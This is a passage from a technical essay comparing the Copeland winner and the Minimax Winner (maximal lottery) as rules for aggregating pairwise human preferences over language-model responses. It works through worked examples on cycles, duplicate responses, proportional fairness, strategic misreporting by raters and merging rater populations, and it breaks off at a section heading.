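Even on the stronger assumption, the argument covers only cases in which one option beats all the others. A strict generalisation of the Copeland winner would have to agree with it whenever there is one, and a finite set of options always has one. In the four-option example, the Minimax Winner gives a probability of 1/3 to c, which isn't a Copeland winner if we count wins. The claim fails even if we require the Copeland winner to be unique, because Dudík and colleagues give a five-option example in which the Minimax Winner never draws the sole Copeland winner. It also fails for the sum, since the Minimax Winner never draws y in the three-response example.

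It does hold for the Condorcet winner, which Swamy and colleagues seem to have in mind elsewhere in the paper. For instance, they ask whether their algorithm would be slow "if there exists" an optimal policy or Copeland winner. The question makes little sense if the winner comes from a count, because a finite set then always has at least one winner. They answer by assuming that one policy beats each of the others by more than some amount Δ, and that the margins among the others are at most Δ. That policy is a Condorcet winner and also has the largest sum of margins, so their result about the algorithm's speed holds whichever formula we use.

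Dudík and colleagues more accurately treat the Copeland winner and the Minimax Winner as different generalisations of the Condorcet winner. They argue that the Minimax Winner, which is a lottery, is the more natural one.

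## When do the two winners agree, and how far apart can they be?

The Copeland winner and the Minimax Winner agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner. When there isn't, they may still pick the same options, or the Minimax Winner's lottery may never draw the Copeland winner.

### When one option beats all the others

As the earlier sections showed, a Condorcet winner c is the only Copeland winner, and the Minimax Winner always draws it because any other lottery would lose to it. To see by how much, let m be the smallest of c's margins, which is above zero. A lottery w that draws c with probability w(c) has this expected margin against c:

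P(w,c) = −Σ w(y) P(c,y) ≤ −m × (1 − w(c)), summed over all options y other than c

The right-hand side is negative unless w(c) is 1. The inequality also shows that an approximate winner, meaning a lottery whose worst margin is at least −ε, draws options other than c with probability at most ε/m. If ε is 0.02 and c's smallest margin m is 0.2, the lottery must draw c at least 90% of the time. If m is only 0.02, the lottery might never draw c, because always drawing a runner-up that loses only to c, by 0.02, gives a worst margin of −0.02.

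The proof depends on outright wins. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle and x ties with all three. Always choosing x is a Minimax Winner, because nothing beats x. But x has no wins, so it comes last on a Copeland score that counts only wins.

Suppose a reward function gives each response a score, and raters pick the response with the higher score more than half the time. If a single response has the highest score, it beats every other, so both rules choose it. This holds no matter how noisy the raters are or how the margins depend on the scores. If two responses share the highest score, they tie with each other and beat the rest. Both are Copeland winners, and every lottery over the two is a Minimax Winner.

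The result extends to policies if one policy in the set gives the best response to every prompt. Otherwise, the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a developer has three models, A, B and C, and three equally common prompts. The reward function ranks their responses ABC on the first prompt, BCA on the second and CAB on the third, and raters always pick the response with the higher reward. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. This is the three-rater cycle with prompts in place of raters, and it comes from a single reward function.

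### When a small group beats all the others

The proof for a Condorcet winner also works for groups. If every member of a group T beats every option outside T, both rules choose only from T.

Suppose T contains t of the n options. Each member of T beats all n − t outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the n − t − 1 other outsiders, so every Copeland winner is in T. A Minimax Winner computed from the options in T alone is a lottery that at least ties with every member of T and beats every outsider, so on average it beats any lottery that sometimes draws an outsider.

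Social choice theorists call the smallest such group the top cycle. If no pair ties, it can't have exactly two members, because one would beat the other and everything else. If it has three, they form a cycle in which each loses once, so all three are Copeland winners. The formula for a cycle of three also gives each a positive probability, so the two rules select the same options. The rules can differ only when the top cycle has at least four members.

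With four members, the only possible pattern of wins, up to relabelling, is the one in the earlier four-option table, where every result follows alphabetical order except that d beats a. The Copeland winners are a and b, with two wins each. The lottery draws from a, b and d if a's margin over b is 0.59, and from a, c and d if it is 0.61, so it can leave out a Copeland winner.

The lottery can't leave out both Copeland winners. If it never drew a, it would be choosing among b, c and d. Since b beats the other two, the lottery would have to draw b every time, and would then lose to a. So if no pair ties, the lottery can miss every Copeland winner only when there are at least five options.

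### Five options where the lottery misses the Copeland winner

Dudík and colleagues give an example with exactly five. Each cell shows the margin of the row's option over the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
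| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Option 4 is the only Copeland winner. Its margins also have the largest sum, 0.4, so it is the Borda winner too. But the Minimax Winner draws options 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each and never draws option 4. Its expected margins are:

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0 |
| 2 | (0.5 + 0 − 0.5) / 3 = 0 |
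| 3 | (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0 |
| 4 | (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.033 |
| 5 | (−0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.017 |

This lottery is the only Minimax Winner. A second one would have to tie with it, so it couldn't draw option 4 or 5, and the formula for a cycle of three gives the other three options equal probabilities.

The two choices have very different worst cases. Option 4 loses to option 1 by 0.5, so a rival who always chose option 1 would win 75% of the comparisons, while no rival can expect to win more than half against the lottery. Yet the lottery beats option 4 only 51.7% of the time.

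The lottery leaves out option 4 because it beats options 2 and 3 too narrowly to make up for its heavy loss to option 1. If both wins were by more than 0.25, option 4 would beat the lottery, and the lottery would no longer be a Minimax Winner. With margins of 0.3, for instance, the new Minimax Winner draws options 1, 3 and 4 with probabilities 3/13, 5/13 and 5/13.

The change at 0.25 is abrupt. If option 4 wins 62% of its comparisons with options 2 and 3, the lottery never draws it. At 63%, the lottery draws it about 40% of the time. Option 4 is the Copeland winner in both cases.

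The disagreement can be larger with more options. If we add 95 options that lose to all of the first five, option 4 beats 98 of its 99 opponents and no other option beats more than 97, but the lottery stays the same and still never draws option 4. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions*, a survey of rules that use only the direction of each result, that the Copeland winners are the options that would need the fewest results reversed to become Condorcet winners. Option 4 would need only one reversal, but that would require more than a quarter of the raters to switch from option 1 to option 4.

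### When only the direction counts

If we replace each margin in the five-option table with its sign, every win counts as 1. The old lottery then loses to option 4 by 1/3, because option 4 beats two of the three options that lottery draws. The new Minimax Winner draws options 1, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. These three options form a cycle, so the new lottery ties with each of them. It beats option 2 by 1/3, because options 1 and 4 beat option 2 and option 3 loses to option 2. It also beats option 5 by 1/3, because options 3 and 4 beat option 5 and option 1 loses to option 5.

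The Copeland winner is now in the support, so the size of the margins kept it out before. When only the direction of each pairwise preference counts and there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery gives some probability to any option with exactly one loss.

Suppose x loses only to a, and the Minimax Winner is a lottery that never draws x. Everything else the lottery can draw loses to x, so it must draw a at least half the time to avoid losing to x. It can't draw a every time, because some option beats a. It must also avoid losing to a, so at least one of the other options it draws, say c, beats a. But then the lottery loses to c, because at least half of its draws are a, which loses to c, and some of the rest are c itself, which only ties. A Minimax Winner can't lose to any option, so the lottery must sometimes draw x.

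With graded margins, by contrast, the lottery left out an option that won 98 comparisons out of 99.

In tournaments, the two winners can still disagree in two ways. First, the lottery can draw options that aren't Copeland winners. In the four-option pattern, the Copeland winners are a and b, while the bipartisan set, the support of the tournament's Minimax Winner, is a, b and d. The two sets are the same in every smaller tournament. Although c and d have one win each, the lottery can draw d but never c, because d is the only option that beats a.

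For the same reason, the lottery can draw the option with the fewest wins. Suppose a, b and c form one cycle and d, e and f another. Both a and b beat d, e and f, but c loses to all three. This gives a and b four wins each, d, e and f two each, and c one. The lottery draws a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. It ties with those three and beats each of the others by a margin of 1/3. Brandt and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't necessarily measure how strong the options are. They add that if a rule picked only the most probable options, one of those options could lose its place by winning an extra comparison.

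Second, the lottery can leave out every Copeland winner. In *A Set-Theoretical Comparison of C2 Social Choice Correspondences*, De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon describe a 1995 paper by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton on pairs of rules that use only the direction of each result, which asked whether one rule's choice always contains the other's and, if not, whether the two always overlap. For the Copeland winners and the bipartisan set, the answer to both questions is no. Brandt and colleagues report that the Copeland winners can all lie outside the minimal covering set, which always contains the bipartisan set.

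Eight options are enough for a concrete example:

| Option | Beats | Wins | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | q, b, y, z | 4 | 1/9 |
| q | r, b, y, z | 4 | 1/9 |
| r | p, b, y, z | 4 | 1/9 |
| b | c, x, y, z | 4 | 1/3 |
| c | p, q, r, x | 4 | 1/3 |
| x | p, q, r, y, z | 5 | 0 |
| y | c, z | 2 | 0 |
| z | c | 1 | 0 |

Option x is the only Copeland winner, but the lottery never draws it. Options b and c both beat x and together have a probability of 2/3, so the lottery beats x by 1/3. It also beats y and z by 1/3 each and ties with the other five options. In the Copeland score, x gets three wins for beating p, q and r, which have identical results against all the other options. The lottery gives those three a combined probability of only 1/3.

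Brandt, Dau and Seedig (2015), in *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions*, used an exhaustive computer search to study such questions. They define the disparity index of two rules as the number of options in the smallest tournament where the rules differ, and the separation index as the number in the smallest tournament where they choose no option in common. For the Copeland winners and the bipartisan set, the argument above shows that the disparity index is four, and the example shows that the separation index is at most eight.

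In every tournament, both rules select only uncovered options. One option covers another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. A Copeland winner is never covered, because the covering option would have more wins. Brandt and colleagues report that the bipartisan set contains no covered option either.

With graded margins, this is no longer true of the lottery. In the earlier four-option table, b covers c, because b beats c and d while c beats only d. But when a's margin over b is 0.61, the lottery can draw c but never b. Option c beats d by 0.6, while b beats d by only 0.4, and c loses to a by less than b does.

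The two rules can also agree exactly in a large tournament without an obvious winner. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023) construct a tournament of 36 options in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*. Each of the nine options in the bipartisan set beats 19 others and loses to 16. Each of the remaining 27 beats 17, so the same nine options are the Copeland winners.

### How often do they agree in practice?

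Zoghi and colleagues checked how often the rules disagree on real data, using random subsets of the 136 search rankers. The lottery's support included at least one Copeland winner in 99.94% of the subsets and all of them in 94.2%. Dudík and colleagues also found that the options in the support tended to have high Copeland scores.

The two rules almost always had at least one option in common, but their full selections matched less often. The Borda winner was in the lottery's support in 77.66% of the subsets but was a Copeland winner in only 51.49%. So in at least 26% of the subsets, the lottery's support included an option that wasn't a Copeland winner, which means the two rules selected exactly the same options in at most 74%.

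Dudík and colleagues examined more than a million subsets and found no support with more than five options. Fewer than 0.03% had five, and the vast majority had one or three. A support of one means that, barring ties, there was a Condorcet winner, so the two rules had to agree. A support can have an even number of options only by coincidence. For example, it can have exactly two only if they tie.

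By contrast, if a coin toss decides each result and the number of options m is odd, the bipartisan set has m/2 members on average, according to Brandt and colleagues. With three options, six of the eight possible tournaments have a Condorcet winner and two are cycles, so the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 1.5. With 135 options, it would be 67.5. Brandt reports that the lottery also gives a positive probability to half the options on average when the margins follow fairly general symmetric distributions.

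The gap probably exists because the search rankers differ in quality. A ranker that sorts by a useful feature beats most of the others, whereas coin tosses give no option a general advantage. Brandt and colleagues make a similar point about real-world data, where Condorcet winners tend to be common.

The ranking results may not carry over to a language model's responses. All the subsets come from a single table of 136 rankers, so the larger ones are nearly identical. Any two subsets of 130 rankers share at least 124. The clicks came from one type of simulated user and one set of expert labels, so there were no groups of users with opposing tastes. Finally, each ranker is a policy, and its margins are averages over many queries.

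That last feature makes the data more relevant to comparisons between whole models. Xu and colleagues' averaged verdicts contained no cycles among 20 language models, so the two rules agree there unless some models tied.

For a few responses to a single prompt, the proofs are more useful than the ranking data. In the image study by Zhu and colleagues, at least 85% of prompts produced no cycle. With five designers, no pair can tie, so both rules choose the same image on those prompts. On the other prompts, the lottery still gives at least one Copeland winner a chance of being drawn, because there are only four options.

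We can't tell from either source of evidence how large the Minimax Winner's support would be over hundreds of responses sampled from one model. Many of those responses would be about equally good, so the winner of a comparison might depend mostly on the raters' tastes. The results could then look more like the random tournaments than like the search rankings.

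## Why choose a lottery that no opponent beats?

When the two rules disagree, a developer needs a reason to prefer one of them. The usual argument for the Minimax Winner has three premises:

1. The developer knows only how often raters prefer one option to another.
2. Anyone may propose any option, or any lottery over options, as a replacement for the current choice.
3. A choice is open to complaint if a random rater would prefer the replacement more than half the time.

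When majority preferences form a cycle, every option in it loses to another. A developer who tested each new version against the current one and kept the winner would keep returning to versions they had already replaced, even though a majority preferred each change.

A lottery is immune to complaint exactly when its expected margin against every option is zero or more, which makes it a Minimax Winner by definition. So anyone who accepts the premises and wants a choice that nobody can complain about must pick a Minimax Winner. The logic is sound, so the disagreements are about the premises.

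The "opponent" in the definition is any possible replacement for the chosen lottery. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) defines the lottery through a "Condorcet game" in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a lottery, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes an adversary who picks a different distribution. Bob and the adversary don't have to exist, since taking the minimum over opponents simply checks the chosen lottery against every replacement.

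Sometimes the opponent is real, though. Brandt gives the example of programs that learn a game by playing each other, where the lottery serves as a "universal sparring partner" that, on average, wins at least as often as it loses against any other program.

### Why not toss a coin between the Copeland winners?

If the trouble with a Copeland winner is that it's a single option, a simpler remedy might be to randomise among the Copeland winners. This doesn't work in Swamy and colleagues' four-option example, where a and d are the Copeland winners and d beats a with probability 1. An even mixture of the two has this expected margin against d:

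1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 0 = −0.5

Always choosing d would therefore win 75% of the comparisons against the mixture. Changing the odds helps only a little. If the mixture draws a with probability p, it loses to d by p, and its margin against c is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The best choice is p = 1/3, where it loses to both c and d by 1/3. To do better, the lottery has to sometimes draw c, which isn't a Copeland winner.

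This is one of two reasons Dudík and colleagues give for preferring the Minimax Winner. They write that Copeland winners can lose "both individually and as a collective" to an option that isn't one of them. Their other reason concerns duplicate options, which the next section covers.

### The worst opponent or a random one?

The Borda winner, by contrast, does best against an opponent drawn uniformly at random. The two criteria can conflict sharply. In the five-option example, option 4 does much worse than the Minimax Winner in the worst case. But by Dudík and colleagues' figures, it wins 54% of the time against an opponent drawn uniformly from all five options, while the Minimax Winner wins 50.5%.

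The Borda test makes sense if the opponent is drawn at random, as when a website shows each response next to another from a fixed pool. More generally, a developer who knows how likely each opponent is can calculate every option's average margin and choose the one with the highest, without randomising, but developers rarely know those probabilities.

The worst-case test needs no such probabilities. It suits situations in which challengers, such as a competitor or the developer's own next round of training, can search for the strongest replacement. It is too cautious if nobody would ever propose the one damaging replacement.

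In practice, this caution may lower the average win rate only slightly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons in each run. A standard reward-based method, which picks the Borda winner, beat a uniformly random film 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a method that computes the Minimax Winner.

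### What the average leaves out

The Minimax Winner's guarantee is an average over the lottery's draws and the raters, so it may not hold for a particular draw or rater.

If the responses form a majority cycle, then whichever one the lottery draws, a majority prefers some other response. This is also true of any response chosen without a lottery, so it isn't an objection to randomising itself.

But the lottery can send a response that loses to another by a much larger majority than necessary. In Brandt's three-option example, the lottery draws b one time in three, even though a beats b every time. Someone who cares about the majority against the response after the draw, rather than against the lottery before it, therefore has a reason to prefer the Simpson–Kramer rule, which always picks c, the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

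Brandl and colleagues think people will accept lotteries more readily for decisions that come up often, because good and bad draws then even out. They suggest using lotteries to choose where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next, and they concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. Good and bad draws also even out for a developer whose model answers millions of prompts, but not for a user who asks about a tax form once.

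For a single person, the guarantee depends on how that person compares lotteries. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) study people who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, and interpret this preference as a way to keep the chance of regret low. Averaging these comparisons over all raters gives the expected margin.

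On this view, no other lottery can be at least as good as the Minimax Winner for every rater and better for at least one, because it would then have a positive expected margin against the Minimax Winner, which no lottery has.

However, this view ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from the same paper, a person ranks four options, from best to worst, as a, b, c, d. They are indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and d, because the toss is as likely to turn out better as worse. Most people would take b if d were a disaster. These preferences also need not be transitive. The same person is indifferent between the toss for a or d and a toss for b or c, but prefers getting b for certain to the toss for b or c.

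The same gap appears when we combine different people's choices. Suppose 51% of users find response a slightly clearer than b, and the other 49% can't understand a at all. The margin is still 0.02 in favour of a. This is a serious objection to the Minimax Winner, but it applies equally to the Copeland winner and any other rule that uses only pairwise choices. Answering it requires different data, such as ratings of how much each response helped, which bring back the problem of comparing different people's scores.

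### Does the lottery protect a minority?

Swamy and colleagues claim that the Minimax Winner never makes "a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". They object that the Copeland winner could leave half of an evenly split population unsatisfied.

Every lottery over two tied options is a Minimax Winner, including one that always picks the same option. Brandl and colleagues say that any deterministic choice in such a tie violates basic fairness conditions. That seems right, but it makes fairness the reason to toss a coin, since a fixed choice also passes the worst-case test.

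A fair tie-break would solve the problem for an exact tie, but not for a split of 51 to 49. Always choosing the majority's option is then the only Minimax Winner, and the other 49% never get what they prefer. Kim and colleagues make this point for any majority above one half. They add that the outcome flips if a few raters change their minds.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that the lottery returns a distribution when there is "debate" among a few options. In its simulation, three people in five preferred blue to red, and the trained model answered blue with a probability close to 1. The model spread its answers evenly over three colours only when the preferences formed a cycle. So "debate" has to mean a cycle or an exact tie rather than ordinary disagreement.

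With more options, the favourite of a much smaller group can win every draw. In a version of a case from Kim and colleagues, there are ten responses. The first is the favourite of 11% of raters, the second of 9%, and each of the others of 10%. Raters who share a favourite are evenly split on every pair that doesn't include it. The first response then beats the second by 0.02 and each of the rest by 0.01, so the Minimax Winner always draws it, and 89% of raters never see their favourite.

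A weaker version of Swamy and colleagues' claim does hold. Suppose a share s of the raters prefer some replacement y to everything the lottery can draw. Each of them contributes −1 to the expected margin against y, and each of the others contributes at most 1. The margin is therefore at most

(1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

A Minimax Winner's expected margin is never negative, so s is at most one half. This means that no majority can unanimously prefer the same replacement to every option in the support. A "significant portion" therefore has to mean more than half, and its members have to agree on the replacement. The four-option example showed that the Copeland winner lacks even this guarantee.

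### Giving each group its share

People who want minorities to have some chance of deciding the outcome can use random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and chooses that rater's favourite. If raters split 51 to 49 between two options, the options get probabilities of 51% and 49%.

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires each option's probability to be at least α times the share of raters who rank it first, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's size, and only a group that contains everyone can guarantee that its favourite is chosen. Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms in their strongest forms, while the Minimax Winner and the Borda winner violate both.

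However, nobody can compute random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons. Every margin is zero if half the raters rank three options abc and half rank them cba, and also if half rank them bac and half cab. But b is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the raters' favourite in the second. The developer could ask raters for their favourites directly, but that is impractical when there are thousands of possible responses.

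Kim and colleagues therefore work from an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an option first will choose it in every comparison, so the share of raters who rank it first can't exceed the lowest share it gets in any comparison. Their rule makes each option's probability proportional to that lowest share. Applied to the earlier population of 20 raters, in which x is the Condorcet winner and y the Borda winner, it gives:

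| | Lowest share in any comparison | Actual share of first places | Probability under the proportional rule | Probability under the Minimax Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 55% | 55% | 50.0% | 100% |
| y | 45% | 35% | 40.9% | 0% |
| z | 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 0% |

The probabilities are fairly close to the true shares, although the calculation doesn't use them. But a developer who always sent x would beat this lottery 52.5% of the time, which is a reason to object to it. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy proportional alignment and also choose a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists. In the 51 to 49 split, for example, choosing the 51% option with certainty leaves the 49% option with zero probability.

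How much does proportionality cost by the standards of the worst-case test? With two options, not much. If the majority has a share s, the proportional lottery loses to the majority's option by

(1 − s) × (2s − 1)

At 51 to 49 the loss is just under 0.01, so the majority's option wins about 50.5% of the comparisons. The loss is largest when s is 75%, where the majority's option still wins only 56.25%. A developer can avoid shutting out nearly half the population and lose very little against the best replacement.

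The drawback can be much greater with many options. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, and all rank a compromise, k, second. Random dictatorship never draws k, though nine of the ten raters prefer k to any given favourite. The Minimax Winner always draws k, which looks like the better choice here. Kim and colleagues' rule draws k with probability 47.4% and each favourite with probability 5.3%. They note that their notion of proportionality depends only on first choices.

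Their method also has a setting, β, that moves it gradually from proportionality towards the Simpson–Kramer rule. In the film test, raising β increased the win rate against a random film from 59.9% to 77.8%, while α fell from 0.49 to 0. Both standard methods had an α of 0. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on invented preferences among ten colours. The trade-off was similar, but α never exceeded 0.088, so some colours came up far less often than their share of first places.

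The choice between majority rule and proportionality matters most when everyone has to share one policy. If the developer can find out which of two styles each user likes, it can use that style for them, and the 49% lose nothing.

### Would users put up with different answers?

One objection to using a lottery is that a user who asks the same question twice may expect the same answer. Brandl and colleagues reply that, ties aside, the Minimax Winner randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. They cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. Random dictatorship gives every option some probability in almost every election.

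A developer could also draw once for each user and keep the result. As long as the draw doesn't depend on the user's tastes, the expected margins stay the same, because a random user is as likely to get each response as before. But a user who draws a response they dislike will keep getting it, so it is hard to give consistent answers without leaving some users consistently unhappy.

### Can raters gain by lying?

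In an example from Kim and colleagues, 34.3% of raters favour option a, 32.3% favour b and 33.3% favour c, and each group is evenly split on the other two options. The Minimax Winner always draws a, because a narrowly beats both b and c.

Now suppose everyone whose favourite is c claims to prefer b to a. In the reported preferences, b beats a by 0.313, while a still beats c and c still beats b, each by 0.01. The formula for a cycle of three then gives c a probability of 94% and a and b 3% each. A third of the raters have almost secured their favourite by lying about two options they don't much care about. Under Kim and colleagues' proportional rule, the same lie would raise c's probability only from 33.2% to 37.1%.

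That trick requires a third of the raters to coordinate and to know how close the other contests are. Hired raters who work separately would struggle to do this, though an organised campaign on a public voting site might manage it. In the film test, one group's misreporting raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 0.012 under the Minimax Winner, compared with 0.061 under the reward-based method and less than 0.001 under the proportional method at one of its settings.

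Switching to the Copeland winner wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more options, every rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner can reward misreporting if people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. Brandt adds that only random dictatorships are both efficient and immune to misreporting.

Copeland scores can still give an immune rule, though a less efficient one. The randomised Copeland rule chooses each option with a probability proportional to its score. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), it is the only immune rule that treats all voters and all options alike and gives a Condorcet winner a probability of at least 2/m, where m is the number of options. With ten options, the rule would choose an option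 that beats all the others only 20% of the time.

The Minimax Winner does have one advantage over the Copeland winner in the incentives it gives voters. Hervé Moulin found in 1988 that under any rule that picks a single option and always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists, a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. Brandt and colleagues report that the Minimax Winner avoids this problem as long as voters compare lotteries in the way just described.

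## What happens when duplicates are added or groups are merged?

Dudík and colleagues' second reason for preferring the Minimax Winner is that adding copies of an option can change the Copeland winner. In the Minimax Winner's lottery, the copies split the original option's probability, and the other options' probabilities stay the same.

Copies are likely when the options are a language model's responses. A developer who samples 100 answers to the tax-form question might get one answer 60 times in slightly different words. Dudík and colleagues point out that a large set of policies may also contain many identical ones, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* mentions near-duplicate agents that come from testing small variations on one design.

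### Copying one option in a cycle

In Dudík and colleagues' example, *a* always beats *b*, *b* always beats *c* and *c* always beats *a*. Each also beats *K* weaker options, so all three are Copeland winners with *K* + 1 wins. The Minimax Winner gives each a probability of 1/3.

Now add a′, an exact copy of a. It ties with a and has the same margins as a against everything else.

| | Wins | Wins and ties | Wins minus losses |
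|---|---|---|---|
| a and a′ (each) | K + 1 | K + 2 | K |
| b | K + 1 | K + 1 | K − 1 |
| c | K + 2 | K + 2 | K + 1 |

(Dudík and colleagues' figures for wins and ties are one higher, because they count each option as tying with itself.)

Option b is no longer a Copeland winner on any of the three scores, because it now loses to both a and its copy a′. Option c gains because it beats both of them. It wins alone on two of the scores and shares first place with a and a′ on the third, which counts ties as wins.

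The Minimax Winner still draws b and c with probability 1/3 each, and a and a′ share the other 1/3 in any proportion. Against c, for example, the lottery loses if it draws a or a′ and wins if it draws b. Each outcome has probability 1/3, so the lottery still ties.

If we count wins, adding enough copies of an option will make an option that beats it the Copeland winner. In the earlier five-option example, two extra copies of option 1 raise option 3 from two wins to four and leave option 4, the original Copeland winner, on three. Someone who can submit options can therefore change the winner without changing any rater's preferences. If 60 of 100 sampled responses are versions of one answer, a response's Copeland score depends mostly on whether it beats that answer.

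A Condorcet winner remains one when copies of other options are added, because it beats the copies too. A developer doesn't need a lottery just to guard against copies. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) name two rules that don't randomise, always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and are immune to copying: ranked pairs and split cycle.

### Variants that raters can tell apart

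Two versions of an answer are rarely exact copies, and raters may find one clearer. Brandl and colleagues allow for this with components, which are groups of options that every rater ranks with no other option in between. All members then have the same margin against any given outsider, but raters can still prefer some members to others.

A rule is cloning-consistent if the probabilities of options outside a component don't depend on how many members the component has or how raters rank those members against each other. Composition-consistency also requires each member's probability to equal the component's total probability multiplied by the probability that member would get if the component's members were the only options.

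To see why the Minimax Winner satisfies this, let a single member b stand in for the whole component. Let u be a Minimax Winner over b and the outsiders, and let v be a Minimax Winner over the component's members alone. Build a lottery w that draws from u and, whenever u gives b, draws a member from v instead. If u gives b with probability s, the expected margins of w are:

| Opponent | Expected margin of w |
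|---|---|
| An outsider y | P(u,y) |
| A member x of the component | P(u,b) + s × P(v,x) |

None of these terms can be negative, so w is a Minimax Winner. Brandl and colleagues also prove that every Minimax Winner has this form.

Options p, q and r in the earlier eight-option example were such a group, which is why they split 1/3 equally, getting 1/9 each. If 51% of raters had preferred p to q and to r, p would have received the whole 1/3.

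The proof uses only the margins, so it still works if a few raters rank another response between two variants, as long as the variants have equal margins against each outsider.

### Near-duplicates

Real paraphrases will usually fail even that test, because their margins against other responses differ slightly. The old lottery still does almost as well as before. Suppose a new response y′ has margins within δ of y's against every existing option, including y itself. Then

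P(w,y′) ≥ P(w,y) − δ ≥ −δ

so a lottery w that was a Minimax Winner before y′ arrived still wins at least 1/2 − δ/2 of its comparisons with y′. This holds however many near-duplicates the developer adds.

The new Minimax Winner can still be very different from the old one. Suppose x beats y by 0.01, so the lottery always draws x. If we add a paraphrase y′ that ties with y but beats x by 0.01, no Minimax Winner ever draws x, even though only one rater in a hundred treats y′ differently from y when comparing them with x.

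*Evaluating Agents* lists clone consistency among the properties of the Minimax Winner and describes it as a guarantee that near-duplicates don't change the ranking. The example shows that this description is too strong, since the proof covers only variants with equal margins against each alternative outside their group.

A weaker statement follows from continuity. Brandt notes that the Minimax Winners are upper hemi-continuous in the margins, which means that as the margins approach a limit, the lotteries can only approach Minimax Winners of the limiting table. So if the original lottery was unique, the combined probability of an option and its near-duplicates approaches the option's original probability as the differences between them shrink to zero. How small the differences have to be depends on the other margins, and with a lead of 0.01 they have to be very small.

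### Merging two groups of raters

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in two countries and both groups of raters lead to the same lottery. It would be odd if pooling the data ruled that lottery out, and population-consistency forbids it. When two separate groups choose the same lottery, the merged group must choose it too, though it may also choose others. Brandl and colleagues suggest that such a condition stops a planner from gaining by how they divide the electorate.

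The proof for the Minimax Winner takes one line. If the first group makes up a share λ of the merged group, every merged margin is a weighted average of the two groups' margins, and so is the expected margin of any lottery w:

P(w,y) = λ × P₁(w,y) + (1 − λ) × P₂(w,y)

If w is a Minimax Winner in both groups, neither term in the equation is negative for any y, so w is also a Minimax Winner in the merged group. The equation also applies when w is only approximately a winner. If w's worst margin is −0.02 in one country and −0.04 in another of equal size, its worst margin in the two together can't be worse than −0.03.

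A merged group can have Minimax Winners that neither original group had. For example, one group could be the three-rater cycle and the other three raters with the opposite rankings. In both groups, the only Minimax Winner is the lottery that draws each response with probability 1/3. When the groups are merged, every pair of responses ties, so every lottery is a Minimax Winner.

*Evaluating Agents* lists the Copeland rule as failing population-consistency. A small example with nine raters shows how:

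| Raters | a against b | a against c | b against c | Copeland winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six: two each for abc, bca and cab | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 | a, b and c |
| Three: two for bac, one for abc | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 | b |
| All nine | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 | a |

Both groups choose b, but the merged group chooses only a. No pair ties, so the failure doesn't depend on how we score ties.

If ties count as wins, an option can be a Copeland winner in each of two groups but not when they merge. Two groups from a proof by Brandl and Brandt give an example. The first group has three raters, with the rankings abc, bca and cab, so all three options are Copeland winners. The second has two raters, with the rankings acb and bac. There, a beats c and the other pairs tie, so neither a nor b loses and both are Copeland winners. When the groups merge, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, so a is the only Copeland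 winner.

Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that picks options without randomising can be population-consistent and also choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. According to Brandl and Brandt, with three options this conflict arises among electorates of at most nine voters, and nine is the smallest limit for which this is true.

The Minimax Winner also drops b when the two groups in the nine-rater example are merged. The six raters' lottery draws b a third of the time and the three raters' lottery always draws it, but the merged lottery always draws a. This doesn't violate population-consistency, because the two groups chose different lotteries. The condition requires the merged group to keep a lottery only if both groups chose it, so it allows b to be dropped even though both groups' lotteries can draw it.

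Two groups are also unlikely to produce exactly the same lottery unless they have the same Condorcet winner. In that case the Copeland rule satisfies the condition too, because an option that beats every other option in both groups also does so in the merged group. So the condition will seldom separate the two rules on real data. It matters mainly for the theorem that follows.

### The only rule with both properties

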